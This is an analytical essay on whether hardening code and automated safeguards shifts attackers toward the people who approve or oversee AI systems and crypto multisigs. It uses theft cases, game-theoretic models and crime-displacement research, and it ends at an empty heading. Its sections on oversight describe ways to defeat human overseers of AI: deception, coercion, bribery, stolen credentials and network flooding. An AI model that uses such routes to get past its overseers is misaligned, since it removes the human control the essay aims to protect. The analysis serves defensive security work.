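# Does hardening automated safeguards move attackers to the people who oversee AI?

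## Safeguards, key holders and approvers: the basic ideas

In criminology, displacement means that offenders blocked from one route or target switch to another. Researchers developed the idea for burglary and street crime, but it applies to any system with more than one safeguard, including those that hold cryptocurrency and those that let artificial intelligence (AI) act under human supervision.

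Suppose a system has two safeguards. One is a program that refuses actions that break its rules. The other is an approver, a person who must consent before the system does anything important. The owners can harden the program (make it harder to attack) by paying auditors to search the code for mistakes or by proving mathematically that it does what its specification requires. An attacker who relied on bugs in that program could then give up, find someone else's system with worse code, or target the approver, who is as easy to fool as before.

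Many plans for controlling powerful AI systems rely at some point on a person who can refuse to approve an action, so it matters how often attackers target that person and which attackers do. Cryptocurrency provides something close to a test, because it has used both automated safeguards and human approvers for years to protect very large sums. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the people with the keys approved a disguised transaction without checking its full details. The thieves therefore needed no flaw in the program that held the money, and outside researchers found none, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which promotes the wallet software involved.

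### From request to execution on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. On Ethereum, one of the largest, an ordinary account has a private key, a secret number used to sign transactions from the account. Anyone can check a signature, but producing a valid one requires the key. As the documentation page *Ethereum accounts* puts it, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys." The network requires no other proof of identity, so anyone with a copy of the key can spend the money in the account.

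A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. It has an account but no private key, and it runs only when a transaction reaches it. A code exploit is a theft that uses a flaw in the program's own logic. A multisig is an account, usually itself a smart contract, that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign, for example 3 of 5. Each key holder, whether a person or a machine, is called a signer.

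Suppose a lending project keeps its treasury in a 3-of-5 multisig and wants to pay a contractor. An employee enters the contractor's address and the amount in the wallet software. This is the request, and it doesn't move any money yet. The software turns it into a transaction, which includes a destination, an amount and a data field with instructions for any contract at the destination. According to *Transactions*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, the first four bytes of the data field select a function and the rest are its inputs. In the page's example of a token transfer, the amount 990,206,452 appears as 3b0559f4 after a long run of zeros.

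Three of the five signers now have to look at this data and sign. What they see depends on their wallets. Some wallets can translate the data into a sentence, such as an offer to swap 1,000 of one token for at least 0.25 of another, but only if the contract's developers have supplied the necessary descriptions. Otherwise, a signer may see only the raw characters. Approving a transaction without being able to see what it will do is called blind signing, and even a careful signer can easily end up doing it.

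Once a transaction has three signatures, it can go to the network, where it waits in a pool until a validator, one of the computers that extend the ledger, puts it in a block. The multisig's code then runs its checks. In the multisig that the Safe Ecosystem Foundation documents, the code computes the transaction's hash (a short fingerprint of its exact contents), confirms that every signer is a current owner, validates each signature and compares the number of approvals with the threshold. These checks don't cover whether the payment makes sense, and if they pass, the money moves. After a while the block becomes final, and reversing it would take an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars.

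Besides approving payments, multisigs often hold more dangerous administrative powers over a project's other contracts, including the power to upgrade them. Three signatures can therefore replace a contract even after auditors have checked every line of it. *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that audits by blockchain specialists rarely record weak access arrangements as findings, and that bug-hunting contests discourage people from reporting them. (Trail of Bits sells the broader reviews that it recommends.) One of its proposed remedies is the timelock, an enforced delay between approval and execution during which somebody with the right role can cancel the action. Without a timelock, a malicious action can go through as soon as the last signature arrives. The delay gives defenders some hours or days to respond, but it is worthless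 if nobody is monitoring the queue.

Some projects give these powers to a governance vote, in which holders of the project's token decide and code carries out the result. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide to one software package for such votes, describes the stages. Somebody submits a proposal containing a list of actions in machine-readable form and a description in ordinary language. After a delay, a day in the guide's example, the software fixes everyone's voting power, and voting opens for a week. The proposal passes if a majority favours it and enough tokens take part. Most such systems set this quorum at 4% of the supply. If the project has a timelock, the actions wait there before the code executes them. Voters are collectively approvers, and they share the signers' difficulty because people read the description, but the code executes the list of actions.

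A bridge moves assets between blockchains, which cannot communicate by themselves. One common design locks the assets on the first chain and issues matching ones on the second. The second chain needs confirmation that the deposit happened. In a trusted bridge, as the Ethereum documentation page *Bridges* uses the term, an outside set of verifiers provides it. The set may be very small, and its members may be machines that read one ledger and sign statements for the other without human review.

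### From request to execution in an AI system

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. Suppose a company's accounts department uses one to pay invoices. The agent reads an invoice and writes a request to the payment tool, naming a payee and an amount. The software around the agent checks the request against fixed rules, which might allow small payments to known suppliers and hold everything else. For a held payment, an employee sees a summary, perhaps with the agent's reasons, and clicks to approve or refuse it. If the employee approves, the software sends the request to the bank using the company's credentials, and the bank makes the payment.

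In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, an automated system cannot take certain actions until a person approves them. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that fixed rules are enough when engineers can write down in advance everything the machine may do, as they can for a fuel injector pump. Otherwise, designers need a person to judge cases as they come up. But if the person's job is to approve what a computer has already decided, the result can be "a veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. Manheim and Homewood think the arrangement can work, but they want it designed deliberately, with a sound argument that the particular system gives the person effective control.

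An overseer, by contrast, watches an AI system and intervenes when it goes wrong. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) describe how the AI system sends operating data to the overseer, who sends back interventions such as a shutdown command or a correction to the model's parameters. Users send in reports, managers send instructions, and an outside board may send guidelines. Decision-support software interprets the data for the overseer. Attackers can target the people, the software or the channels between them, so Ditz and colleagues treat oversight as a new attack surface (a set of points where someone could try to break in) as well as a safeguard.

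An action that needs approval does not happen if the approver does nothing, whereas a system under oversight keeps running unless the overseer intervenes. An attacker therefore has to get the approver to say yes but only has to keep the overseer from intervening. Flooding the overseer's network with traffic, one of the attacks that Ditz and colleagues consider, may be enough to do that.

A person's consent turns both the treasury payment and the agent's payment from a request into an act. A compromised program can write the request as well as an uncompromised one can. Once the person consents, the multisig counts signatures and the payment software registers a click, but neither can distinguish a considered yes from a mistaken or frightened one. A signature covers the exact contents of a transaction, so an attacker cannot alter the transaction afterwards and has to mislead the signer beforehand.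 But a click in an approval window may be only an entry in the company's own software, and somebody who controls that software may be able to change the action later or invent the click.

### Three ways past the human check

It is tempting to file every theft that leaves the code alone under human error. That puts together cases that need quite different defences.

In the plainest case, the **deceived or coerced approver**, an attacker gets a person to consent. The approver may have a false picture of what the request does, or may understand it perfectly and say yes under threat or for a bribe. (Ditz and colleagues keep threats and bribes apart, because a threat takes away an overseer's self-control and a bribe corrupts the overseer's intentions, two of the four conditions they use for effective oversight.)

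An attacker can use a **staff member as a way in** by deceiving a developer or system administrator, or by infecting the right laptop, to gain that person's access to important machines. Teaching staff to read approval requests carefully doesn't help here, because the staff member never sees one.

In the **misused signing machine** case, an automated service holds a key and signs whatever passes its checks, without a person approving each signature. An attacker who controls the service, or the information it relies on, can make it sign.

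A single theft can combine these. At Bybit, the attackers reached the deceived signers through a developer's machine at the wallet provider. In April 2026, attackers took tokens worth about $292 million from a bridge belonging to the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO. According to the incident report from LayerZero, the company whose messaging system the bridge used, the attackers had deceived one of its developers six weeks earlier. From there they got into the servers that supplied blockchain data to LayerZero's signing service, and the service confirmed a forged message as genuine. The bridge required only one verifier, so the contract accepted that confirmation and released the tokens. No human approver was involved, so a clearer approval screen would have made no difference, but a second, independent verifier could have stopped the theft.

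Stolen keys are harder to classify. If malicious software copies a private key from a signer's laptop, the attacker can sign alone, without the signer's consent. The theft therefore most resembles the case of the misused signing machine, even though it began with a person who had authority. Ditz and colleagues similarly observe that once an attacker has an overseer's login details, everything the attacker does appears in the system as the overseer's own work.

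An operator-side attack deceives, coerces or bribes a person with authority or access, or infects that person's device. Examples include deceiving an approver, using a staff member as a way in, and copying a key from a signer's laptop. Infrastructure compromise is a wider category that blockchain data firms use in their statistics. It covers theft through keys, credentials or signing systems, whether or not the attacker deceived anyone, so a rise in it is rather weak evidence that attackers are turning to people.

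### What would count as displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* distinguishes five forms of displacement, in which offenders change their time, place, target, method or type of offence. An attacker who stops looking for bugs in a project and starts deceiving its signers has changed method. If the attacker instead moves to a rival project with unaudited code, that is a change of target, and it puts no extra pressure on any signers. The offender is the same in both cases. When police arrest a dealer and a newcomer takes over the corner, that is replacement, which the Center does not count as displacement.

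So the claim that hardening moves attackers to people is true only if attackers who had been using code exploits turn to operator-side attacks because the hardening closed the old route.

Shares of stolen money cannot establish that attackers have switched targets. Suppose thieves get $60 million through code exploits and $40 million through operator-side attacks in one year. Audits then improve, and the next year's figures are $20 million and $40 million. The operator-side share rises from 40% to 67%. This could happen without anyone switching, if some of the people who exploited code stopped and those who deceive signers took as much as before.

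If operator-side losses instead rise to $60 million, displacement becomes plausible, since the increase equals half of the $40 million saved on code. But a new gang or a rise in the price of the tokens that signers guard could produce the same figures. Even if it is displacement, the audits helped, because total losses fell from $100 million to $80 million. The Center calls displacement benign when the harm that moves is smaller than the harm prevented, and malign when the move makes matters worse, for instance by shifting offenders to more serious crimes.

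Police researchers have seen cases where crime appeared to move but hadn't. After a street-corner marijuana market closed in Newport News, Virginia, people claimed that the trade had moved to another market. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that, on closer inspection, the other market was much smaller and sold heroin, and none of the former marijuana dealers had turned up there.

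The equivalent check for crypto theft is to follow particular groups over time. Investigators attribute both the Bybit and the KelpDAO thefts to the North Korean hackers known as TraderTraitor, but two thefts by deception don't show that the group switched to deception. In its statement on Bybit, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation calls the hackers by their other name, Lazarus, and describes them as already well known for tricking developers out of their credentials. They would count as displaced only if they had earlier carried out a series of code exploits that stopped as code improved. It would also help to compare projects with and without audited code. If operator-side attacks rise just as fast in both, the audits are probably not the cause.

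Hardening can also have the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which protecting one target also reduces attacks on unprotected ones. For example, a project against commercial burglary might also reduce shoplifting. In the two-safeguard system, thieves who encounter hardened code would lose interest in the approver as well. Both effects are hard to measure when offenders move to crimes that are rarely discovered. A theft through a bribed signer appears on the public ledger like any other, but the bribe does not, and investigators may well record the case as a stolen key.

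## What models of attackers predict

Whether a thief who meets hardened code goes after the signers or gives up depends largely on what each option would earn. In the simplest model of this choice, an attacker wants a prize worth V and knows several routes to it. Route i succeeds with probability pᵢ and costs cᵢ to attempt, so on average it earns

pᵢ × V − cᵢ

The attacker takes the route with the highest net gain and doesn't attack if no route has a positive net gain. The cost covers months of work, payments to accomplices and, to the extent it can be priced, the risk of prison.

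### A worked example

Suppose an attacker can either look for a bug in a treasury's code or try to deceive its signers. With made-up figures, the routes compare like this:

| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Average profit, $100m treasury | Average profit, $10m treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, before hardening | 5% | $0.2m | $4.8m | $0.3m |
| Code, after hardening | 0.5% | $1m | −$0.5m | −$0.95m |
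| People | 4% | $1m | $3.0m | −$0.6m |

At the $100m treasury, the attacker first targets the code. The owners then pay for audits, which make usable bugs much rarer and more expensive to find. Attacking the code now loses money on average, so the attacker targets the signers instead.

The owners' expected loss per attack falls from $5m to $4m. If they had assumed that the attacker would keep trying the code, they would have expected it to fall to $0.5m, so displacement removes $3.5m of the apparent $4.5m saving. They are still better off, but under the formula they could also end up worse off, because attackers choose targets by profit, while the owners lose the gross amount, before the attacker's costs. If deceiving the signers cost $5m and worked 8% of the time, it would still net the attacker $3.0m, and the attacker would still target the code before the audits. The audits would then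 raise the owners' expected loss from $5m to $8m, which is malign displacement.

At the $10m treasury, the same audits leave no profitable route, so the attacker stays out. Before the audits, attacking the code is profitable at any treasury above $4m, whereas deceiving signers is profitable only above $25m. The audits therefore protect treasuries between $4m and $25m and send the attackers of richer ones to the signers. A group that has never deceived anyone, however, might have to spend $5m on a deception that costs a practised group $1m, and it would then leave the signers of the $100m treasury alone. Displacement should therefore occur mainly among capable attackers and rich targets.

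Small changes in these figures can change the attacker's choice, and the defender's best response can shift abruptly too. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the defender's best level of spending can jump as a system's initial vulnerability varies. It also finds that when attackers respond to defenses, defenders should generally spend substantially more than the Gordon–Loeb model recommends, because that model leaves out the attacker's response.

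### The weakest link, once and repeatedly

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied systems whose reliability depends on the efforts of several people. In his weakest-link game only the lowest effort counts, as with a city wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch. Nobody gains by trying harder than the least careful person, so everyone comes down to the level of whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. When people's costs differ, a larger group is less reliable, because it is likelier to include somebody for whom care is very expensive. (If everyone is identical, numbers make no difference.)

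This prediction is harsher for a treasury than in the worked example. Once the code is as hard to get past as the signers, further auditing adds no protection, and a sensible developer stops paying for it. A multisig softens this a little, since an attacker usually has to get past several signers.

Varian adds an attacker in a closing note, making the chance of failure depend on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. Otherwise, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying. When the prize is worth the same to both sides, only their costs of effort determine which outcome occurs. This complicates the prediction about rich targets. A rich treasury attracts more determined attackers, but its owners also have more reason to protect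 it. The worked example ignores the owners' extra motivation by giving both treasuries equally careful signers.

Defenders rarely get everything right in advance and usually learn from attacks. In Böhme and Moore's (2010) "iterated weakest link" model, the defender knows what each defence costs but has only a rough idea of which attack is easiest. In each round, the defender chooses what to protect. The attacker, who knows what each attack really costs, then takes the cheapest open route if the attack is profitable. The defender can close that route before the next round.

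One numerical example has an asset worth $1 million, 25 possible threats and a loss of $25,000 per attack. A defender who knows the true costs blocks eleven threats and suffers no attacks, because the expense of the other fourteen deters the attacker. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to invest buys twelve defences, and attacks come in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add defences later starts with nine and is attacked in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a return on security spending of 52.8% instead of 31.2%, because less money goes on unneeded defences. When uncertainty is much higher, the defender with one chance buys nothing and suffers an attack in every round.

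Böhme and Moore therefore think that some breaches are side effects of a sensible strategy. They cite British card fraud, which moved to foreign cash machines and remote purchases faster than banks had foreseen after they introduced PINs in shops. For a treasury, the model suggests that owners will repair the code as long as losses come through it, and change nothing about the signers until an attacker shows that they are now the weakest link. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to cover work done on code before its release, which raises the attacker's costs and reduces the defender's uncertainty about where the flaws are.

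### How much a defender loses by only reacting

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compares a defender who reacts to attacks with one who plans ahead. It represents a system as a network of states, such as "controls the web server" and "controls the database". An attacker moves from state to state and collects a reward at each. The defender divides a fixed budget among the connections between states, and spending more on a connection raises the attacker's cost of using it. The attacker's incentive is the return on attack, which is the payoff divided by the cost.

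In the worked example, the return on attack at the $100m treasury is 25 for the code and 4 for the signers. The audits reduce the code's return to 0.5, so an attacker who maximises this ratio switches to the signers, as one who maximises profit does. Under this measure, leaving a route with no protection is especially bad for the defender, because the attacker's cost there is zero and the return has no upper limit. Barth and colleagues give an example with a web server in front of a more valuable database. The best plan splits the budget equally between them, because spending everything on the database would let an attacker take the web server at no cost.

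Barth and colleagues model a reactive defender who starts with no defences and no information about the system. After each attack, the defender moves some budget towards the connections that the attacker used and away from the others. They prove that, over enough rounds, this brings the attacker's return arbitrarily close to what the best fixed plan would allow, even though the planner knows the whole system from the start. Reacting can do better than planning if the planner has misjudged what attackers want. For instance, a company that finds five equally severe flaws may spend equally on all five when attackers are using only one.

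The result needs attacks that the defender can observe and survive, and a budget that the defender can move without penalty. It also needs patience. For a system with two parallel routes that are equally hard to defend, the formula in the paper guarantees a return within 10% of the best plan's only after about 28,000 rounds, taking each route's "attack surface" as one. (This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real defender may well learn much faster.)

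Reacting to attacks is a poor way to protect a multisig that holds most of a project's money. One approved transaction can empty it, and Barth and colleagues say that reacting is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, after which there is no next round. Worse, as long as thieves attacked only the code, the reactive rule would move money from protecting the signers to auditing the code. Other projects can learn from an attack that ruins one project, because it shows them which link is weak, but they then have to act on a loss they didn't suffer themselves.

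The model also does not specify where discouraged attackers go. Barth and colleagues imagine them attacking a different organisation or starting a legitimate business. Both outcomes are equally good for the first defender, but only attacking another organisation counts as displacement.

### When the attacker sees the defences first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. This model fits blockchains fairly well, because an attacker can study a contract and count the signatures it requires before acting.

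Varshney and Wu (2026), in *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture*, use such a game to decide how to divide a future mobile network into modules. An attacker chooses a path through the network and how much effort to put in. The yield of a path is the value of its target multiplied by the chance of passing every step undetected. Attackers try harder when the yield is higher, so in the basic version of the model losses are proportional to the square of the yield. If that held for the $100m treasury, the fall from $5m to $4m per attack would reduce total losses by 36%, because attackers would also attack less.

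Attackers in the model differ in their capability and in their fixed costs, which include the risk of being identified. Lowering the yield of the best path can only shrink the set of attackers who find attacking worthwhile. But a new route is worth more to those who remain, because they give up less by abandoning the old ones. In Varshney and Wu's illustration, better detection reduces the number of profitable attacker types from four out of ten to none, while the value of a new route relative to the existing ones rises from 0.824 to 1.124 in the model's units.

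The treasury example shows why both can happen. Before the audits, the attacker would not have targeted the signers even if deceiving them were free, because that route brings in $4.0m on average and the code route nets $4.8m. After the audits, the attacker would pay up to $4.0m to deceive the signers. The audits removed the better option without making the signers more lucrative. A second round of code audits would not raise the $4.0m limit, because the attacker's alternative is now not to attack at all.

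Varshney and Wu call the shrinking set of attackers "a comparative-static result, not a prediction", meaning it describes how the model's solution changes when one quantity changes and the rest stay fixed. They chose their figures for illustration and did not estimate them from incidents. The new attack routes in their model run through network equipment, so applying the result to people requires a further inference.

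Another Stackelberg model helps show how much hardening it takes to deter an attacker altogether. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) describe a race between an attacker and a defender to find a flaw in an AI system. If the defender finds it first, nothing happens. If the attacker does, the attacker profits until the defender repairs it. The attacker makes no effort once the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates reaches a threshold. That threshold rises with the attacker's gain and skill at searching, and falls as searching gets more expensive.

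Below the deterrence threshold, the attacker's effort can rise as defences improve, because the attacker has to work harder to have a chance of succeeding. In Majumdar and Chavan's formula, with the speed of repair held constant, effort peaks when defences are at a quarter of that threshold, where half of attacks succeed. The chance of a successful attack keeps falling as defences improve, so a rise in attempts doesn't show that the defences are failing.

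Full deterrence may also cost more than it saves. If the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, then under the paper's condition deterrence is worthwhile when speeding up discovery costs the defender at most half of what the same speedup costs the attacker. The size of the prize cancels out, as it does in Varian's game.

### Where the assumptions are weak

All of the predictions about switching assume that the attacker has to choose one route. At the $100m treasury, both routes were profitable before the audits, so a gang with two teams could have tried both. Varshney and Wu also analyze a version of their game with several simultaneous campaigns, in which the effort put into each depends only on its own yield and cost. Hardening the code then raises the share of attacks that target signers, but not the number of those attacks. Displacement therefore occurs only if attackers are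 short of skilled people or time. The best-resourced attackers are the most able to switch, but they may have little shortage of either and may have been attacking signers all along.

Attackers also have to know how hard each route would be. They can read a contract's code, but they can't easily find out how carefully five strangers check what they sign. Barth and colleagues mention an intruder who attacks the human resources computers without realising that the sales database is a better target and poorly defended. Ignorance like this would delay displacement until one attacker's success showed others the new route, and then several groups might switch at once.

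Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, distinguish attackers who see the defences and pick the best remaining target from those who strike at random. Suppose there are ten treasuries of $10m each, the owners can make one perfectly safe, and an attacker will try to empty one. The protection saves nothing against an attacker who sees the defences, but it prevents a tenth of the expected loss from one who strikes at random. If one treasury instead holds $100m and the other nine hold $10m each, protecting the largest saves $90m against the attacker who sees the defences and an average of $10m against the random one. Bier and Gutfraind call a system defensible if a modest investment saves a large share of its value, so a system with many equally attractive targets is not defensible against an attacker who can see the defences and switch targets.

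The formula gives each route a single chance of success and a single cost, but both vary between attackers. Finding a bug in a contract takes programming knowledge, while deceiving a developer over several weeks takes patience, a false identity and often malware. To switch, a code specialist has to learn the new skills or hire people who have them. If few can, audits will drive the code thieves out, and any growth in attacks on operators will come from newcomers, which is replacement rather than displacement.

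Finally, the human route may become more or less profitable for reasons other than better code. Owners who pay for audits may also give their signers better screens. If that cut the attacker's chance from 4% to 2% and raised the cost to $2.5m, even the $100m treasury would have no profitable route left. If attackers instead got better at deception and succeeded 6% of the time, the human route would net $5.0m and they would prefer it to unaudited code. Varshney and Wu note that AI could make new kinds of attack cheaper to develop while automated patching makes ordinary ones harder. Operator-side thefts would then rise as the code improved, but the improvement would explain only part of the rise.

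### What evidence could prove the models wrong

Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, discuss a problem with judging defences by the attacks that no longer happen. They were writing about software that screens files and network traffic for known attacks. When one kind of attack disappears, the defence may be working, or attackers may have moved to something that pays better for reasons unrelated to the defence. Counting attacks can't distinguish the two. They propose running a defence only part of the time to see whether the attacks come back. This test doesn't work for contract audits, which can't be undone, so the evidence about treasuries has to be more indirect.

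Studies of other hardened targets, such as aircraft and cars, can test whether offenders switch to other targets at all. If one crime fell and no other rose, even though the same offenders could reach other profitable targets, the formula would be missing something important about offenders. A fall in crime against unprotected neighbours, known as diffusion of benefits, would be even harder to explain. Hardening one target can't make another less attractive to fully informed attackers, so such a fall would mean that attackers are guessing.

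Crypto theft statistics can test the prediction about size. If the worked example is roughly right, audits should deter attackers from targeting small treasuries, and operator-side thefts should be few and large. Frequent operator-side thefts from small projects would be evidence against the example, or would at least mean that deceiving people costs far less than $1m.

Attackers have been displaced only if they exploited code before they turned to deceiving people, and accounts of individual thefts can show whether they did. If a group spent months deceiving a project's staff while the project's code had a publicly known bug that was easy to exploit, either the group didn't know how much effort and risk each attack involved, or the effort and risk were quite different from what outsiders imagine.

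Governance votes make it unusually easy to compare the price of an attack with its payoff, because anyone can estimate what enough tokens to win would cost. A treasury worth far more than the votes needed to empty it ought to attract an attacker fairly soon. If many such treasuries went untouched for years with no other safeguard protecting them, that would suggest attackers are much less alert than they are in the models.

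Experiments on people who approve actions measure roughly how likely an attack on the human route is to succeed. With a $100m prize and a cost of $1m, deception loses money on average if it works less than 1% of the time. If approvers proved that reliable under realistic conditions, hardening the code would deter attackers even at the rich treasury. Lists of possible attacks on the overseers of AI systems are weaker evidence, because without success rates or costs they can't refute any of these predictions. They can reveal routes that a defender has overlooked and spent nothing on, and in Barth and colleagues' model those routes give the attacker the best return.

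## What happened when other targets were hardened

Locks, street lighting and car alarms are forms of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of reforming the people who commit them. An old objection is that it only moves crime around. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations of such projects. Of these, 102 allowed a test for displacement or for diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell outside the project's targets. Across the 574 tests in those evaluations, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion in 27%.

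A typical test compares three areas. Suppose a council fits better locks on one housing estate, and burglaries there fall from 100 a year to 60. In the streets around the estate they rise from 100 to 110, and in a similar district across town they stay at 200. The weighted displacement quotient expresses the first two areas as ratios to the third, which allows for citywide trends, and then divides the change nearby by the change on the estate:

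(110/200 − 100/200) ÷ (60/200 − 100/200) = −0.25

A quotient of −0.25 means that a quarter of the burglaries prevented by the locks moved next door. If burglaries nearby had fallen by the same amount instead, the quotient would be +0.25, which indicates diffusion, the spread of the locks' benefit to nearby homes. A quotient below −1 would mean that the locks had increased burglary overall. Only 13 of the evaluations had the figures needed to calculate the quotient. In those, diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement, and any displacement was partial.

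The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide, because many of the evaluations had weak designs and most couldn't compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented.

A later review, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, reports much higher figures. It comes from CREST, a British centre for security research, and covers studies published up to March 2021. It found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that examined displacement, and signs of diffusion in 30 of the 33 that examined diffusion. But Guerette and Bowers counted individual tests, with an average of five or six per evaluation, while CREST counted whole studies, so a study with several tests needed only one positive result to count. The diffusion figure may also be too high, because researchers are more likely to look for diffusion where they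 expect to find it.

Both reviews deal mainly with offenders who move to another place. Far less research covers changes of method, such as switching from attacking code to targeting signers. CREST found only three studies in which offenders changed method, two about burglars facing better doors and one about pirates facing better-guarded ships.

Diffusion of protection to nearby targets seems to depend on what offenders can see. The Netherlands has required burglary-proof windows and doors in all new homes since 1999. According to van Ours and Vollaard's *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, the rule cut burglary in new homes by about a quarter, from 1.1% to 0.8% a year, and burglars also seem to have avoided older homes right beside the new ones. Burglars have to guess from the street which houses are worth trying, whereas someone looking for a bug can read each smart contract's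 code, so one project's audit probably does less to protect other projects.

### Airport metal detectors

The classic example of attackers changing method followed the widespread introduction of metal detectors at airports in the early 1970s. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to evaluate six policies, including the detectors. Their model relates the number of attacks of each kind to recent numbers of every kind, and estimates how much each count shifted when a policy began. It can therefore detect whether one kind of attack fell while another rose.

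After the detectors were introduced, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell. But there were more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside). Kidnappings and barricade missions are close substitutes for hijackings because all three give attackers hostages to bargain with.

Counting incidents can hide the harm in a shift like this. According to the NSF, the American science funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but the harm to people was greater. That would be malign displacement even if the number of incidents fell.

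The counts combine attackers worldwide, so they can't show which kidnappers were former hijackers and which were newcomers. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, accepts that the detectors reduced hijackings but treats the shift to other attacks as only a possibility. It also reports that the field has almost no high-quality evaluations.

### Cars and their keys

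The evidence on cars is much better, because a European law created something close to an experiment. An engine immobiliser prevents a car from starting without its key, which defeats hot-wiring. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, so whether a car had the device depended mostly on when it was made, not on how much thieves wanted it. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compared theft rates for 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008.

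Cars with the device had a theft rate 72% lower than cars without it. This exaggerates the protection, because thieves had also begun to take more of the unprotected cars, whose theft rate was 26% higher than it would otherwise have been. Allowing for that, the reduction is 46%. Displacement therefore accounts for a bit more than a third of the gap between protected and unprotected cars, although the 26% is an imprecise estimate. (All three percentages are really coefficients on a logarithmic scale. Converted exactly, they become 51%, 30% and 37%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a net reduction of 40%.)

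Hardening protected the cheapest cars most, with an effect about twice as large as on mid-range cars. The effect on executive models, which thieves had stolen about four times as often as city cars, was too small to distinguish from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard connect this pattern with police investigators' impression that joyriders gave up more readily than professionals. The pattern also fits the route-choice model, in which hardening deters attackers from low-value targets but not from high-value ones.

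Some of the professional thieves went after keys. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office study by Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016), reports that the share of vehicle thefts in which the offender used a key rose from 9% in 1995 to 46% in 2013/14, according to the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Over roughly the same period, police records of vehicle theft fell from about 508,000 to 75,000. Applying the survey's shares to the police totals gives around 46,000 thefts with a key at the start and 35,000 at the end. The calculation is rough, since it mixes two sources and the last survey had only 43 cases, but it suggests that theft with keys fell much less than hot-wiring and did not grow to replace it.

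Within that total, burglaries in which the thieves also took a car did become more common. In Sandwell, a borough in the English Midlands, they rose from 42 in 1999 to 119 in 2003. Other car thefts there fell by 34%, or about a thousand a year, so the additional burglaries replaced only a small part of them. The practice still spread. *Car Key Burglaries*, a Merseyside Police analysis by Carden, found that by 2008 thieves took a vehicle in 6% of burglaries in England and Wales. In Merseyside, the figure was 13.3% in 2010.

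Morgan and colleagues conclude that better security deterred all but the most committed offenders, some of whom switched to more harmful methods such as burglary and robbery for keys. They attribute only part of the fall in theft to immobilisers. Thefts in England and Wales peaked in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had one, and the researchers' exploratory estimates put immobilisers' share of the later decline at between a quarter and a half. In Australia, thefts kept rising until 2001, probably because so many cars were still unprotected.

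Taking keys from owners was the easiest way to steal a car only until thieves found an easier way around the electronics. Jervis (2025) reports in *Keyless crimes make up 58 per cent of all car thefts* that, in the 2023–24 crime survey, 58% of car thefts involved criminals copying or manipulating the signal from a key fob. *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK*, by Glantz, Williams and Greig, reports that vehicle theft rose 75% over the past decade and describes an expensive arms race between manufacturers and thieves.

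### Chip cards and online fraud

A chip makes a payment card hard to counterfeit but doesn't protect purchases where the buyer only gives the card number. Online and telephone fraud is so an obvious substitute for fraud in shops, and it needs no face-to-face contact. The Boston Fed (2016) lists Australia, Canada, France and the United Kingdom among the countries where such fraud jumped after they switched to chips.

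The United States began its own move to chip cards in 2015, but fraud in remote purchases did not jump. On the main debit card networks, it had already risen from 14.3 cents per $100 spent in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015. According to the Kansas City Fed, it rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years and by slightly more than 2 cents over the two after that, so the trend hardly changed.

One likely reason is that shops remained an easy target, so fraudsters had little reason to move online. American cards kept their magnetic stripes, which criminals could still copy, and buyers often didn't need a PIN. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States?*, found that the counterfeit fraud rate on these networks had not declined and that overall fraud in shops had increased. The American payment industry had also adopted fairly advanced tools against online fraud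 before the chips arrived, which made online fraud less attractive than it had been elsewhere.

A more sceptical account in American Banker attributes the growth of online fraud to e-commerce and data breaches, and little of it to chips. Growth in online shopping can explain a large rise in total losses. Remote purchases on the main American debit networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so losses would have increased fivefold at a constant fraud rate. It less easily explains a rise in the rate itself, which the Kansas City Fed describes in many of the countries that adopted chips earlier. Even there, the main evidence that chips caused this rise is its timing.

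Australia and France later reduced their online fraud rates with stronger identity checks, transaction monitoring and substitutes for stored card numbers, so displacement didn't have to be permanent. Those defences protected online payments, where fraudsters had moved, which better chips could not have done.

### Port employees

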